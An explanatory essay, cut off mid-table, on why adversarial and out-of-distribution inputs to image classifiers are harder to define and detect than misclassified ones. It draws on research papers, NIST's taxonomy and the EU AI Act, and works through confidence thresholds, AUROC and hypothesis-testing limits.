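# Why adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs are harder to define than misclassified ones, and what a reliable test for them would require

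## Three kinds of input a classifier should not be trusted on

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might sort photographs into cats and dogs, or scanned digits into the numerals 0 to 9. The class it picks is called the predicted label. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which learn the task from a large set of examples that people have labelled. They return a label for any input in the right format, even when no label on the list fits. Engineers therefore often add a rule that withholds some answers and passes those inputs to a person, which is called selective prediction.

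In *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2025), Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues proposed one such rule, which rejects an input if its predicted label kept changing late in the network's training. They designed it to catch ordinary mistakes, which it did well. It also gave encouraging first results on images from a different dataset and on images they had altered with an attack. But they cautioned that these two sorts of input are "less well defined" than misclassified ones, because attacks come in many kinds and an input can differ from the training data to many degrees. They left it to future work to establish whether the method could detect such inputs reliably. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), repeats the passage word for word.

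Why are adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs harder to define than misclassified ones, when a single example of each is easy to recognise? And what would someone have to test before calling a detector for them reliable?

### An example of each, in digits

MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 scanned handwritten digits, can supply examples of all three kinds of input. Suppose someone writes a 4 with a nearly closed top and the classifier labels it 9. This input is misclassified, because the image is the kind the classifier was trained on but the label is wrong. Anyone who knows the correct label can confirm the error by comparing it with the classifier's label.

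The same classifier can return only numerals, so any answer it gives for a printed letter B is wrong. Statisticians treat training examples as draws from a source that could produce more like them, which they call the training distribution. For MNIST, that distribution reflects how the digits were handwritten and scanned, and how often each one appears. The letter comes from a different source, so it is out-of-distribution, or OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an airplane shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs.

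An attacker can make an adversarial example by slightly changing the pixels of a clearly written 3 until the classifier labels it 8. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how little computation this takes. The attacker works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every pixel that way by the same small amount. In a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results, the effects of these shifts add up. If the shift is ε, the average size of a weight is m and there are n pixels, the total changes by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε, and an MNIST image has 784 pixels. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

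Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by a quarter of the range from blank to full ink raised the error rate to 99%, though people can still read such images easily. In their best-known demonstration, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after a far smaller shift, about the size of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints this example.

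These kinds of input overlap. The altered 3 is both mislabelled and adversarial, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that adversarial examples may come from inside or outside the training distribution.

### Confidence, thresholds and error rates

The simplest warning sign is the classifier's own confidence. For each class the network computes a raw number, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive shares that add up to one, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum:

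softmax(zᵢ) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_C)), where C is the number of classes.

The predicted label has the largest share, which researchers call the softmax confidence. Because exponentials grow fast, modest differences between logits become large differences in confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the top logit from 2 to 4 increases its share to 94%.

A classifier's confidence can be high on misclassified, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs alike. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST that mislabelled 1.69% of the test digits. Its average confidence was 86% on those mislabelled digits, 92% on printed characters and 91% on random noise. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked mislabelled 89.4% of the adversarially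 altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On inputs like these, 90% confidence does not mean that the classifier is right nine times in ten.

A detector needs less than that from a score, only that bad inputs score differently from good ones often enough to be useful. A detector is any rule that scores each input and flags those whose scores pass a chosen threshold. The table below shows ten invented inputs to a digit classifier. The detector's score is 100 minus the classifier's confidence in percent, so a higher score means the classifier is less confident.

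| Input | Predicted label | Confidence (%) | Detector score | Should the detector catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 0 | 0 | 99 | 1 | no |
| Handwritten 7 | 7 | 98 | 2 | no |
| Handwritten 3, altered by an attacker | 8 | 97 | 3 | yes |
| Handwritten 1 | 1 | 96 | 4 | no |
| Handwritten 2 | 2 | 94 | 6 | no |
| Printed letter B | 8 | 88 | 12 | yes |
| Handwritten 6 | 6 | 85 | 15 | no |
| Handwritten 4 | 9 | 71 | 29 | yes |
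| Handwritten 9 | 9 | 64 | 36 | no |
| Handwritten 5 | 3 | 52 | 48 | yes |

Set the threshold at 20, and the detector flags the last three rows. Two of the four bad inputs are among them, so the detection rate is 2/4, or 50%. One of the six good inputs is there too, the untidy 9, so the false-alarm rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 10 adds the letter B and the 6. Detection rises to 75% and false alarms to 33%. Neither threshold is the correct one; that depends on what a missed input costs compared with a needless check. (It depends also on how rare the bad inputs are, since with very rare ones most alarms can be false even at a low false-alarm rate.)

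To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it is the probability that a random bad input scores higher than a random good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a bad and a good input, and the bad one scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71.

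That figure combines very different results for the three kinds of input. For the two mislabelled digits alone, the bad input wins 11 of 12 pairs, an AUROC of 0.92. For the letter it wins 4 of 6, or 0.67, and for the altered 3 only 2 of 6, or 0.33, which is worse than chance. The scores are the same in each case, so the AUROC differs only because of which inputs someone decided the detector should catch.

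Selective prediction is measured by coverage, the share of inputs the model answers, and selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. With no detector, the classifier in the table answers all ten inputs and gets six right. With the threshold at 20, coverage is 70% and selective accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. With the threshold at 10, they are 50% and 80%. A model that answers fewer inputs is usually more accurate on the ones it does answer.

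However, rejecting more low-confidence answers can stop improving accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with coverage, the share of inputs a network answers, when softmax confidence decided which to reject. They used CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny photographs with 100 and 10 classes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 75.1% at full coverage, 78.2% at 90% coverage and 92.9% at 50%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 92.9% to 98.6% as coverage fell to 70%, but was still only 98.7% at 10% coverage. Some of the mistakes are among the network's most confident answers, so a confidence threshold cannot remove them without rejecting almost everything else.

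### The 2016 baseline

The habit of treating mistakes and OOD inputs together goes back largely to Hendrycks and Gimpel. They posed two problems side by side: predicting whether a trained classifier will get a particular test example wrong, and predicting whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. For both they proposed the same detector, which is the one in the table above: take the softmax confidence and flag the inputs where it is low. They offered it as a baseline, a simple method for later ones to beat, and tested it on images, text and speech. Some of their AUROC figures, in percent:

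| Training data | Catching the classifier's mistakes | Catching OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 97 | 85 (printed characters) to 99 (uniform noise) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93 | 95 (photographs of scenes), 97 (noise) |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 87 | 91 (photographs of scenes), 88 (noise) |
| Film reviews, rated good or bad | 82 | 95 (product reviews), 94 (critics' snippets) |
| Newspaper text, tagged by part of speech | 96 | 80 (tweets), 61 (blog posts) |

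The two problems came to look like one because a single number, which every softmax classifier already computes, worked fairly well for both. The procedure and the metric were also the same, and users would respond to both problems in the same way, by withholding any answer they learned was untrustworthy.

The last row of the table, for blog posts, fits less well. Its AUROC of 61 is not far above the 50 expected by chance, and Hendrycks and Gimpel commented that these examples were unusually close to the training distribution. That explanation is fair, but it means that a poor score on OOD inputs can reflect either a weak detector or inputs that barely differ from the training data. The phrase "from a different distribution" does not specify how large the difference must be. Misclassification does not have this problem, because a noun tagged as a verb is wrong however ordinary the sentence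 is.

The OOD test was also somewhat inconsistent about where misclassified examples belong. In one passage, the in-distribution set contains only the test examples that the classifier labelled correctly, but in the description of the image experiments it contains all of them. This affects how a detector is scored when it flags the 4 that was classified as a 9. The flag is a false alarm if all test digits count as in-distribution, but the digit is left out of the calculation if only correctly classified ones do. For a user who wants to avoid wrong answers, flagging it was a success.

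Li, Lu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the shared score blurs two kinds of uncertainty. Softmax confidence reflects how strongly the network favors one of its known labels over the others, while OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input belongs to the training distribution. An ambiguous digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 should get low confidence even though it is in-distribution. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs may give an airplane high confidence if the airplane happens to share the features that separate the two, because the training never required the network to learn what an airplane looks like.

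Even so, the baseline, plain softmax confidence, remains competitive. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, compared it with eighteen other scores on test sets that mixed ordinary images with OOD ones. They counted an acceptance as good only if the image was in-distribution and its label correct. They measured performance by F1, which balances the share of acceptances that were good against the share of in-distribution images that were accepted and correctly labelled. When the OOD images resembled the training data, none of the eighteen, used alone, beat softmax confidence on either CIFAR-100 or the much larger ImageNet. When the OOD images were more obviously different, some did, by at most one point. The reason to separate the two problems is therefore that the two questions have different answers for some inputs, like the ambiguous digit and the airplane,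 not that softmax confidence failed at the joint task.

In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel left adversarial examples to a separate paper. Rabanser and colleagues tested one score on misclassified, out-of-distribution and adversarial images, a wider range than Hendrycks and Gimpel had claimed for their 2016 baseline.

### What it would mean for a test to be reliable

Suppose a hospital buys a classifier for chest X-rays. The seller reports that its detector catches nine in ten of the inputs it should catch and flags one in twenty of the rest. The test behind those numbers was reliable if the hospital can expect roughly the same performance next month, on inputs nobody has seen yet.

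The seller can measure ordinary mistakes by setting aside some labelled X-rays, running the classifier on them and counting the errors. If the hospital's X-rays come from the same source, next month's mistakes will resemble the ones counted. The hospital can check this by having radiologists label a few hundred of its own X-rays.

To test on OOD inputs, the seller had to choose some foreign images, perhaps photographs of house numbers, which Rabanser and colleagues used as their foreign dataset. The hospital is more likely to meet a knee, a child's chest when the training data held only adults, or pictures from a new scanner. We can't assume that a nine-in-ten catch rate on house numbers carries over to these images without a reason why it should. If the classifier works well on pictures from the new scanner, the hospital may not want those flagged.

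An attacker makes detection harder by choosing inputs with the detector in mind. If the detector catches nine attempts in ten, an attacker who can keep trying will look for the one it misses and reuse it. NIST therefore holds that a defence has to work against unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and that the researchers who propose it should also try to break it. Such testing is slow and difficult, and new defences often look strong until someone tries an attack their designers had not considered.

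## How the three definitions differ

Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct label. The input is misclassified if f(x) ≠ y, regardless of where it came from or who made it. People have to agree on several more things before they can decide whether an input is adversarial or out-of-distribution.

| Verdict | Condition | What someone must fix first |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | f(x) ≠ y | The classifier and the correct label |
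| Out-of-distribution | x comes from a source that differs, in a way that counts, from a reference distribution | The reference distribution, the alternative sources, and whether changes of class, changes of appearance or both count |
| Adversarial | Someone made or altered x in order to cause a wrong output | The threat model (what the attacker knows, may change and wants), usually an original input and a permitted change, and a rule for when the correct label survives the change |

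Two research groups with the same images and labels can report different numbers of OOD or adversarial inputs because they made different choices in the right-hand column.

### Which differences from the training data count

Suppose a classifier is trained on photographs of cats and dogs. A photograph of a fox is an example of semantic shift, because its class was absent from training. A pencil sketch of a cat is an example of covariate shift, because its class is known but it looks unlike the training images ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input feature). Should a detector flag both?

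*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), says that for most tasks a detector should flag only the fox. In the survey's convention, "distribution" refers to the labels, so an input is OOD when its label does not overlap with the training labels. Engineers want a classifier to cope with changes in appearance, so a detector should not reject a sketched cat that the classifier can recognise. The convention also lets test designers check whether inputs are OOD by comparing two lists of classes. One of the survey's examples pairs CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers. The two lists have no classes in common, so the house numbers are clearly OOD, but this is about the easiest case to decide.

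The survey allows exceptions and covers them with a wider definition, under which OOD detection should catch inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". "Want" here refers to what the people who deploy the model want. A hospital may want answers only on images exactly like those in the training data, in which case images from a different scanner count as OOD even though the diseases are the same.

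Changes in appearance may be worth flagging more generally, since they can lower accuracy without any outward sign of failure. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, found "little-to-no consensus" about covariate shift in the literature. They separated changes of style, such as from photograph to sketch, from changes in lighting, camera or sensor noise. Their detector is for the second kind, because those changes can reveal faulty equipment.

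The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* by Valdenegro-Toro (2026) go further and define any input dissimilar to the training set as OOD, so the training set alone fixes the boundary. If the dog photographs cover only some breeds, a clear photograph of a missing breed is OOD. It is hard to decide how dissimilar an input must be, because every new photograph differs from the old ones in some respect, and the notes offer only a rough division into near and far. Some researchers would instead flag whatever the model gets wrong, but Viviers and colleagues objected that every model would then have its own criteria for rejecting data, even on the same dataset.

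The definitions disagree even when written as formulas. Yang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the frequencies of the labels. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call data OOD whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training. They call the shift covariate if P(X), the distribution of inputs, changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same, and semantic if P(Y|X) changes.

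An example helps distinguish these two definitions, which can look equivalent. A digit classifier is trained on equal numbers of 4s and 9s, then used where 9s are three times as common as 4s. No new classes or handwriting styles appear.

- By the formula of Yang and colleagues this is semantic shift, because the label frequencies have changed. By their verbal rule about non-overlapping labels it is not.
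- By the formulas of Tamang and colleagues it depends on whether any images are ambiguous. A clear 9 is as surely a 9 as before. But take a scan that writers of 4s and writers of 9s produce equally often. The probability that it is a 9 rises from 1/2 to 3/4, so P(Y|X) has changed and the shift is semantic.

Other authors define these shifts differently. Valdenegro-Toro gives new classes as an example of feature shift, another name for covariate shift. Viviers and colleagues blur each image and compare the blurred version with the fine detail that the blurring removed. They formally define covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the fine detail but not of the blurred version, and semantic shift as the reverse. A pencil sketch of a cat presumably changes both, so it fits neither definition cleanly. The simplest usage keeps "semantic shift" for inputs of classes absent from training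 and "covariate shift" for known classes whose appearance or frequency has changed.

Defining OOD also requires choosing a reference distribution. This is usually the training data, but safety engineers work from the operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to operate. An input can be inside that domain and still be OOD for the model, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, so the car doesn't have to read it correctly. A rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images is inside the domain, so the car's makers have promised that it will work there, even though the model may never have learned the sign.

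### The same pixels can be in or out

A handwritten ring, scanned into a 28-by-28 grid of pixels, could be a zero from a postcode or a letter O from a surname. The zero belongs to the distribution on which a digit classifier was trained, while the O belongs to a class absent from the training data. The two scans could be identical. A detector that uses only the pixels would then have to give both the same score, so it would be wrong about one of them at any threshold.

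"Out-of-distribution" is therefore a statement about the source of an input. The pixels are evidence about the source, and how strong that evidence is depends on what other sources exist and how common they are. Say that a ring makes up one in ten digits and one in 26 letters. If letters are 1% of all scans, the chance that a given ring is a letter is about 0.4%. If letters are half of all scans, it is about 28%. The image has not changed between those two sentences. (How much a detector can infer from a single input is a problem in hypothesis testing, with limits of its own.)

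In benchmarks, too, whether an input is OOD depends on the choice of source. Yang and colleagues describe a common test in which researchers train a network on six of the ten MNIST digits and treat the other four as unknown classes. If the network learned 0 to 5, an ordinary, neatly written 7 is OOD, even though the same image would be in-distribution for a network trained on all of MNIST.

### What an attacker may change

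For adversarial examples, researchers state their choices in a threat model. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want one particular wrong label or accept any wrong label. If the goal was to have a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign, and the classifier labels it a bicycle, the attack has failed even though the sign is misclassified. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. This knowledge affects which adversarial inputs an attacker can find, but not whether a given input counts as adversarial.

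The most studied definition limits the size of the change. Start from an original x with correct label y. An adversarial example is an x′ with

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where d measures distance and ε is the attacker's budget. Researchers mostly use three measures. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, and L0 is the number of pixels that changed at all. They can rank the same two attacks in opposite order. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1 and brighten all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.01. The L∞ distance is 0.01, the L2 distance is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28, and the L0 distance is 784. Now turn one pixel from white to black instead, and all three distances are 1. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 may do the first and not the second. With an L0 budget of 10, it is the other way round.

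The budget is meant to keep the correct label unchanged, but it is an imperfect proxy. A change too small for people to notice cannot turn a cat into a dog. Closing the two gaps on the left side of a 3, however, alters a small share of the pixels and produces a real 8. A classifier that then answers "8" is right, even though f(x′) ≠ y and the L0 distance is modest. The proxy also fails when a large change does not change the correct label.

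Real attackers often make such large changes. NIST reports that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks, played videos of someone else or used deepfakes. Researchers also looked through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing an optimal perturbation. Changes like these need not stay within a small ε. An unrestricted definition drops this budget and lets the attacker submit any input, provided that people still agree on the correct label. This definition is closer to practice but harder to test, because a person has to judge each input, whereas a formula can check whether a change stays within the budget.

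A third approach defines adversarial examples by intent. Goodfellow and colleagues, as quoted in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), defined them as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Hendrycks and colleagues extended this idea to unaltered photographs. They downloaded photographs of 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, deleted every one that a standard network, ResNet-50, classified correctly, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the network left 8,925, limiting repeats of the same confusion left 1,452, and they chose 80 of those. The full set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. A network that played no part in the filtering labelled about 2% of them correctly, while Hendrycks and colleagues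 estimate that the graduate students who built the set labelled about 90% correctly.

Whether these photographs are adversarial examples depends on the definition. Under a small-norm definition, they are just hard photographs, because there is no original image, perturbation or ε. Under an intent-based definition, they qualify because someone selected them to make models fail. An ordinary holiday photograph of a dragonfly can therefore become adversarial when someone downloads it for this purpose, even though its pixels stay the same. Intent, like the source of a sample, is part of an input's history, which a detector cannot access directly.

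### Three ways to count a successful attack

Even when researchers agree on the threat model, they differ over what counts as a successful attack. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions in use by what each compares with f(x′), the classifier's answer on the altered input. Here c(x) is the correct label of x.

- Prediction change: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The answer differs from the classifier's own earlier answer.
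- Corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The answer differs from the correct label of the original.
- Error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The answer differs from the correct label of the altered input, so the altered input is misclassified.

The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the change did not affect the correct label. Altered photographs usually meet both conditions, so people seldom notice the difference. Diochnos and colleagues showed that the definitions disagree on very simple rules of the form "accept if all of these features are present".

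For example, a sorting machine should accept every letter that has a stamp. Most stamped letters in its training examples also had a printed address, and its classifier learned to accept only letters with both. An attacker is allowed to change one feature.

| Original letter | Change | Correct answer, before and after | Classifier's answer, before and after | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
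|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp, printed | Address now handwritten | accept, accept | accept, reject | yes | yes | yes |
| Stamp, printed | Stamp removed | accept, reject | accept, reject | yes | yes | no |
| No stamp, handwritten | Stamp added | reject, accept | reject, reject | no | no | yes |
| Stamp, handwritten | Address now printed | accept, accept | reject, accept | yes | no | no |
| Stamp, handwritten | Stamp removed | accept, reject | reject, reject | no | yes | no |

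The change from a printed to a handwritten address is the only one that satisfies both conditions, and the only one on which the three definitions agree. Removing the stamp from a printed letter rightly changes the machine's answer, yet this counts as a successful attack under two of the three definitions. Printing the address on a letter that the machine had wrongly rejected corrects the machine's answer, but this also counts as an attack under the prediction-change definition.

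A perfect classifier has no errors for an attacker to reach, so its risk under the error-region definition is zero. Under the other two definitions, it can look fragile because its answers change whenever the correct answer does.

The prediction-change and error-region definitions can give very different values for robustness, meaning the average number of features an attacker must change. Diochnos and colleagues proved that, for random inputs and a learned rule with k features, prediction-change robustness is k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. Error-region robustness is at most one more than the number of features in the shorter of the learned and true rules. So if a classifier has learned a 20-feature rule where the true rule has two, the attacker needs about ten changes under the prediction-change definition and at most three under the error-region definition. A developer who reported the first number would overstate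 the classifier's safety by a factor of three or more. A classic learning algorithm called FIND-S tends to produce such overlong rules.

Diochnos and colleagues recommended the error region as the default definition, and it has the clearest meaning of the three. The error-region risk is the share of inputs that have a misclassified input within the attacker's reach, which is the ordinary error rate if the attacker may change nothing. An adversarial example is then a misclassified input plus a statement of how the attacker may look for it. Measuring this risk requires knowing the correct label of every altered input. Experimenters who generate thousands of altered images do not have those labels, so they keep the changes small, assume that the original labels still apply, and compute one of the other two quantities. Diochnos and colleagues accept this as an approximation, as long as it is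 not treated as the definition.

### Official definitions

Official texts also differ in these ways. The glossary of NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that causes a model to misclassify or misbehave. This definition requires that the sample be modified and that the model fail, but it doesn't mention an attacker. Taken literally, it includes a photograph that a model misclassifies because someone accidentally compressed it too heavily, but not the unmodified dragonfly images. The body of the document gives a narrower description, of samples similar to an original that change the prediction to whatever the attacker chooses.

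The glossary defines out-of-distribution (OOD) data as data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions. The collection time is easy to check from records. But nearly all of a deployed classifier's inputs are collected after its training data, so a literal reading makes nearly all of them OOD, however ordinary they look. By the same definition, a fox photographed in the same session as the training cats would not be OOD.

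The EU's AI Act distinguishes accidents from attacks, though it sets legal requirements and does not define adversarial or out-of-distribution inputs for researchers. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers of high-risk systems must declare the systems' accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Under paragraph 4, systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities, including through "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 for systems in the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 for those under the product laws in Annex I.

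Article 15 does not use the term "out-of-distribution". Machine-learning researchers would treat most of paragraph 4 as non-adversarial robustness, which, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), often concerns distribution shift. The paragraph leaves it to standards and courts to settle whether an unfamiliar class of input is an "inconsistency" in the environment. Paragraph 5's definition is based on intent and covers inputs designed to cause a mistake, whether or not they succeed.

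### Five inputs under each definition

The table below applies the definitions to a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs. The alterations are too small for people to notice, and the classifier labelled both cat photographs correctly before the attacker altered them. An unaltered input counts as its own original.

| Definition | Clean cat, called dog | Sketch of a cat, called cat | Fox, called dog | Altered cat, called dog | Altered cat, called cat |
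|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | yes | no | yes, if "fox" may be a correct label | yes | no |
| OOD, semantic shift only | no | no | yes | no | no |
| OOD, semantic and covariate shift | no | yes | yes | disputed | disputed |
| Adversarial by intent (Article 15) | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Adversarial if altered and successful (NIST glossary) | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Prediction change | no | no | no | yes | no |
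| Corrupted instance | yes | no | as for misclassified | yes | no |
| Error region | yes | no | as for misclassified | yes | no |

The disputed entries reflect a disagreement among the sources about whether adversarial examples are OOD. Yang and colleagues list them as a kind of covariate shift, and Viviers and colleagues treat defence against them as part of the same field, but NIST allows that they can lie inside the training distribution. Both positions are defensible. An attacker who alters images is a new source of data, and in that sense everything the attacker produces is OOD. But if an attacker searches a thousand ordinary scans and picks the one that the classifier misreads, that scan still came from the training distribution, even though the way it was selected is new.

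If changes of class and style count as OOD but an attacker's invisible changes do not, the three sets overlap and none contains another. A clean photo of a cat that a model labels a dog is only misclassified, and a correctly labelled sketch is only OOD. A cat photo that an attacker has altered but the model still labels a cat is only adversarial. If the model labels the altered photo a dog, it is both adversarial and misclassified. The photographs in ImageNet-O, a companion set to ImageNet-A, are all three. Hendrycks and colleagues chose these 2,000 photographs of unknown classes because a network labelled them with high confidence.

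Under other definitions, one category falls entirely within another. If only semantic shift counts as OOD, and the correct label can be one the classifier is unable to output, such as "fox", then every OOD input is misclassified. If any change an attacker makes counts as covariate shift, and covariate shift counts as OOD, then every adversarial example is OOD.

Such choices change the results that people report. Suppose an attacker makes 100 altered images, of which 60 fool the classifier, and a detector flags 50 of those 60 and 10 of the other 40. If only successful attacks count as adversarial, the detection rate is 50/60, or 83%. If every attempt counts, the same detector output gives a rate of 60/100, or 60%. Researchers who count only successes must also decide whether to treat the 10 flagged failures as false alarms or leave them out.

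### When the correct label is in doubt

"Misclassified" is not entirely clear either. People disagree about labels, and some images have several right answers. Many photographs contain objects from more than one class, so when Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, they had graduate students memorise the class list to weed these out. They also avoided groups of classes that tend to overlap, such as "honeycomb", "bee" and "bee house", or "eraser", "pencil sharpener" and "pencil case". Labels can also change their meaning from place to place, as Valdenegro-Toro notes of "soda", "pop" and "coke". Benchmark labels also contain outright errors, and researchers have measured how often.

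Much of this ambiguity can be handled without giving up the definition of misclassification. If several labels are right, the test is whether f(x) is one of them. If people disagree, their votes can replace the single label. For example, if six out of ten readers see a 4 and four see a 9, a classifier that answers "9" is wrong according to 60% of them, and these percentages can be averaged over a test set. The doubt is only about the input's label, and using more readers, or better ones, is a routine way to reduce it.

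The objection is stronger when no available label fits. If a classifier with no "fox" label calls a fox a dog, this could count as a classification error, or the fox could count as an input the classifier should never have been given. The formula f(x) ≠ y doesn't resolve this until someone decides whether y may be a label that is not on the list. Here "misclassified" does depend on a convention, and the same convention separates it from semantic shift.

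Misclassification still differs from the other two categories when everyone agrees about the input. Everyone accepts that the pencil sketch shows a cat, that the training set held only photographs, and that the classifier answered "cat". These facts are enough to determine whether the sketch is misclassified, but not whether it is OOD. Asking another hundred annotators would not help, because someone still has to decide what the detector is for. Similarly, for the altered cat that the classifier still calls a cat, one can know every pixel of the original and the altered copy, who made the change and why, and still have to decide whether a failed attack counts as adversarial.

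## Mathematical limits on detection

Even if people agree on what counts as OOD, they may not be able to detect it. A deployed detector usually has to classify each input separately, so statisticians treat OOD detection as a hypothesis test on a single observation. The null hypothesis is that the input x came from the training distribution, P, and the alternative is that it came from some other distribution, Q. The correct decision depends on both P and Q, but the designer can learn a lot about P from the training data and almost nothing about Q.

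### The same number under two alternatives

Suppose each input is a single number and P is N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The detector receives x = 2.5. Only about 1.2% of draws from P lie that far from zero. Whether x is evidence of another source depends on the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), where p is the density of P and q is the density of the other source (roughly, how much probability each distribution puts near x).

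- If the other source is N(3,1), the ratio is e^(3x − 4.5), which is e³ or about 20 at x = 2.5. The number favours OOD by 20 to 1.
- If the other source is N(0, 0.5²), a narrower bell curve with the same centre, the ratio is 2e^(−1.5x²), or about 1/5,900. The number favours in-distribution by 5,900 to 1.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, against a single specified Q, no detector has a higher detection rate than one based on this ratio with the same false-alarm rate. But the best detector for the first alternative flags large numbers, while the best detector for the second flags numbers close to zero, which are the most ordinary ones under P.

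A designer who has not specified an alternative distribution might flag anything further than 1.96 from zero, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5% on N(0,1). This rule flags 85% of draws from N(3,1) but only about one in 11,000 from N(0, 0.5²).

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that every score that gives the same value to some different inputs has such blind spots. For any such score, there is another distribution on which the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so the detector does no better than chance. For the rule above, which scores inputs by their distance from zero, one such distribution comes from drawing numbers from N(0,1) and dropping any minus sign. The resulting numbers are all positive, but their distances from zero have the same distribution as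 before.

A source that makes every number negative also has the same distances. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) extended the proof to this situation, where a score cannot separate two shifts from each other or from the training data. Using networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found that common scores separated most kinds of shifted image from ordinary ones but were poor at identifying which kind of shift had occurred.

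Researchers still often leave the alternative hypothesis unspecified. In *TSRE*, Gao, He and colleagues (2025) set up their detector as a test of whether or not an input comes from the training distribution. For CIFAR-100, they evaluated it on four image collections, which in practice served as the alternative.

The choice of OOD collection can change which detector is best. In their 2025 critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues studied a detector that measures how far an input's features, the numbers a network computes just before the logits, lie from the nearest class of training examples. When they kept only the feature directions that best separated ImageNet from one OOD collection, the detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the directions chosen for a collection of new object classes made detection worse on photographs of textures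 and of wildlife, so nobody could have picked the right directions from the training data alone.

### An exact measure of difference

If P and Q are both known, there is an exact limit on how well any detector can do. Let R be the set of inputs that a detector flags. Its false-alarm rate is P(R), and its miss rate, the share of OOD inputs it fails to flag, is 1 − Q(R). Adding them gives

false-alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − [Q(R) − P(R)].

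The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV, is the largest value that Q(R) − P(R) can take for any set R. Therefore

false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q).

A detector reaches this limit by flagging every input for which q(x) is greater than p(x). For N(0,1) against N(1,1), it flags everything above 0.5, and the false-alarm and miss rates are 31% each, for a sum of 0.62. For N(0,1) against N(4,1), it flags everything above 2, and the two rates are 2.3% each, for a sum of about 0.05.

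| Other source | TV distance from N(0,1) | Lowest possible sum of false-alarm and miss rates | Best detection rate at 5% false alarms | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1), no shift | 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.5 |
| N(1,1) | 0.38 | 0.62 | 26% | 0.76 |
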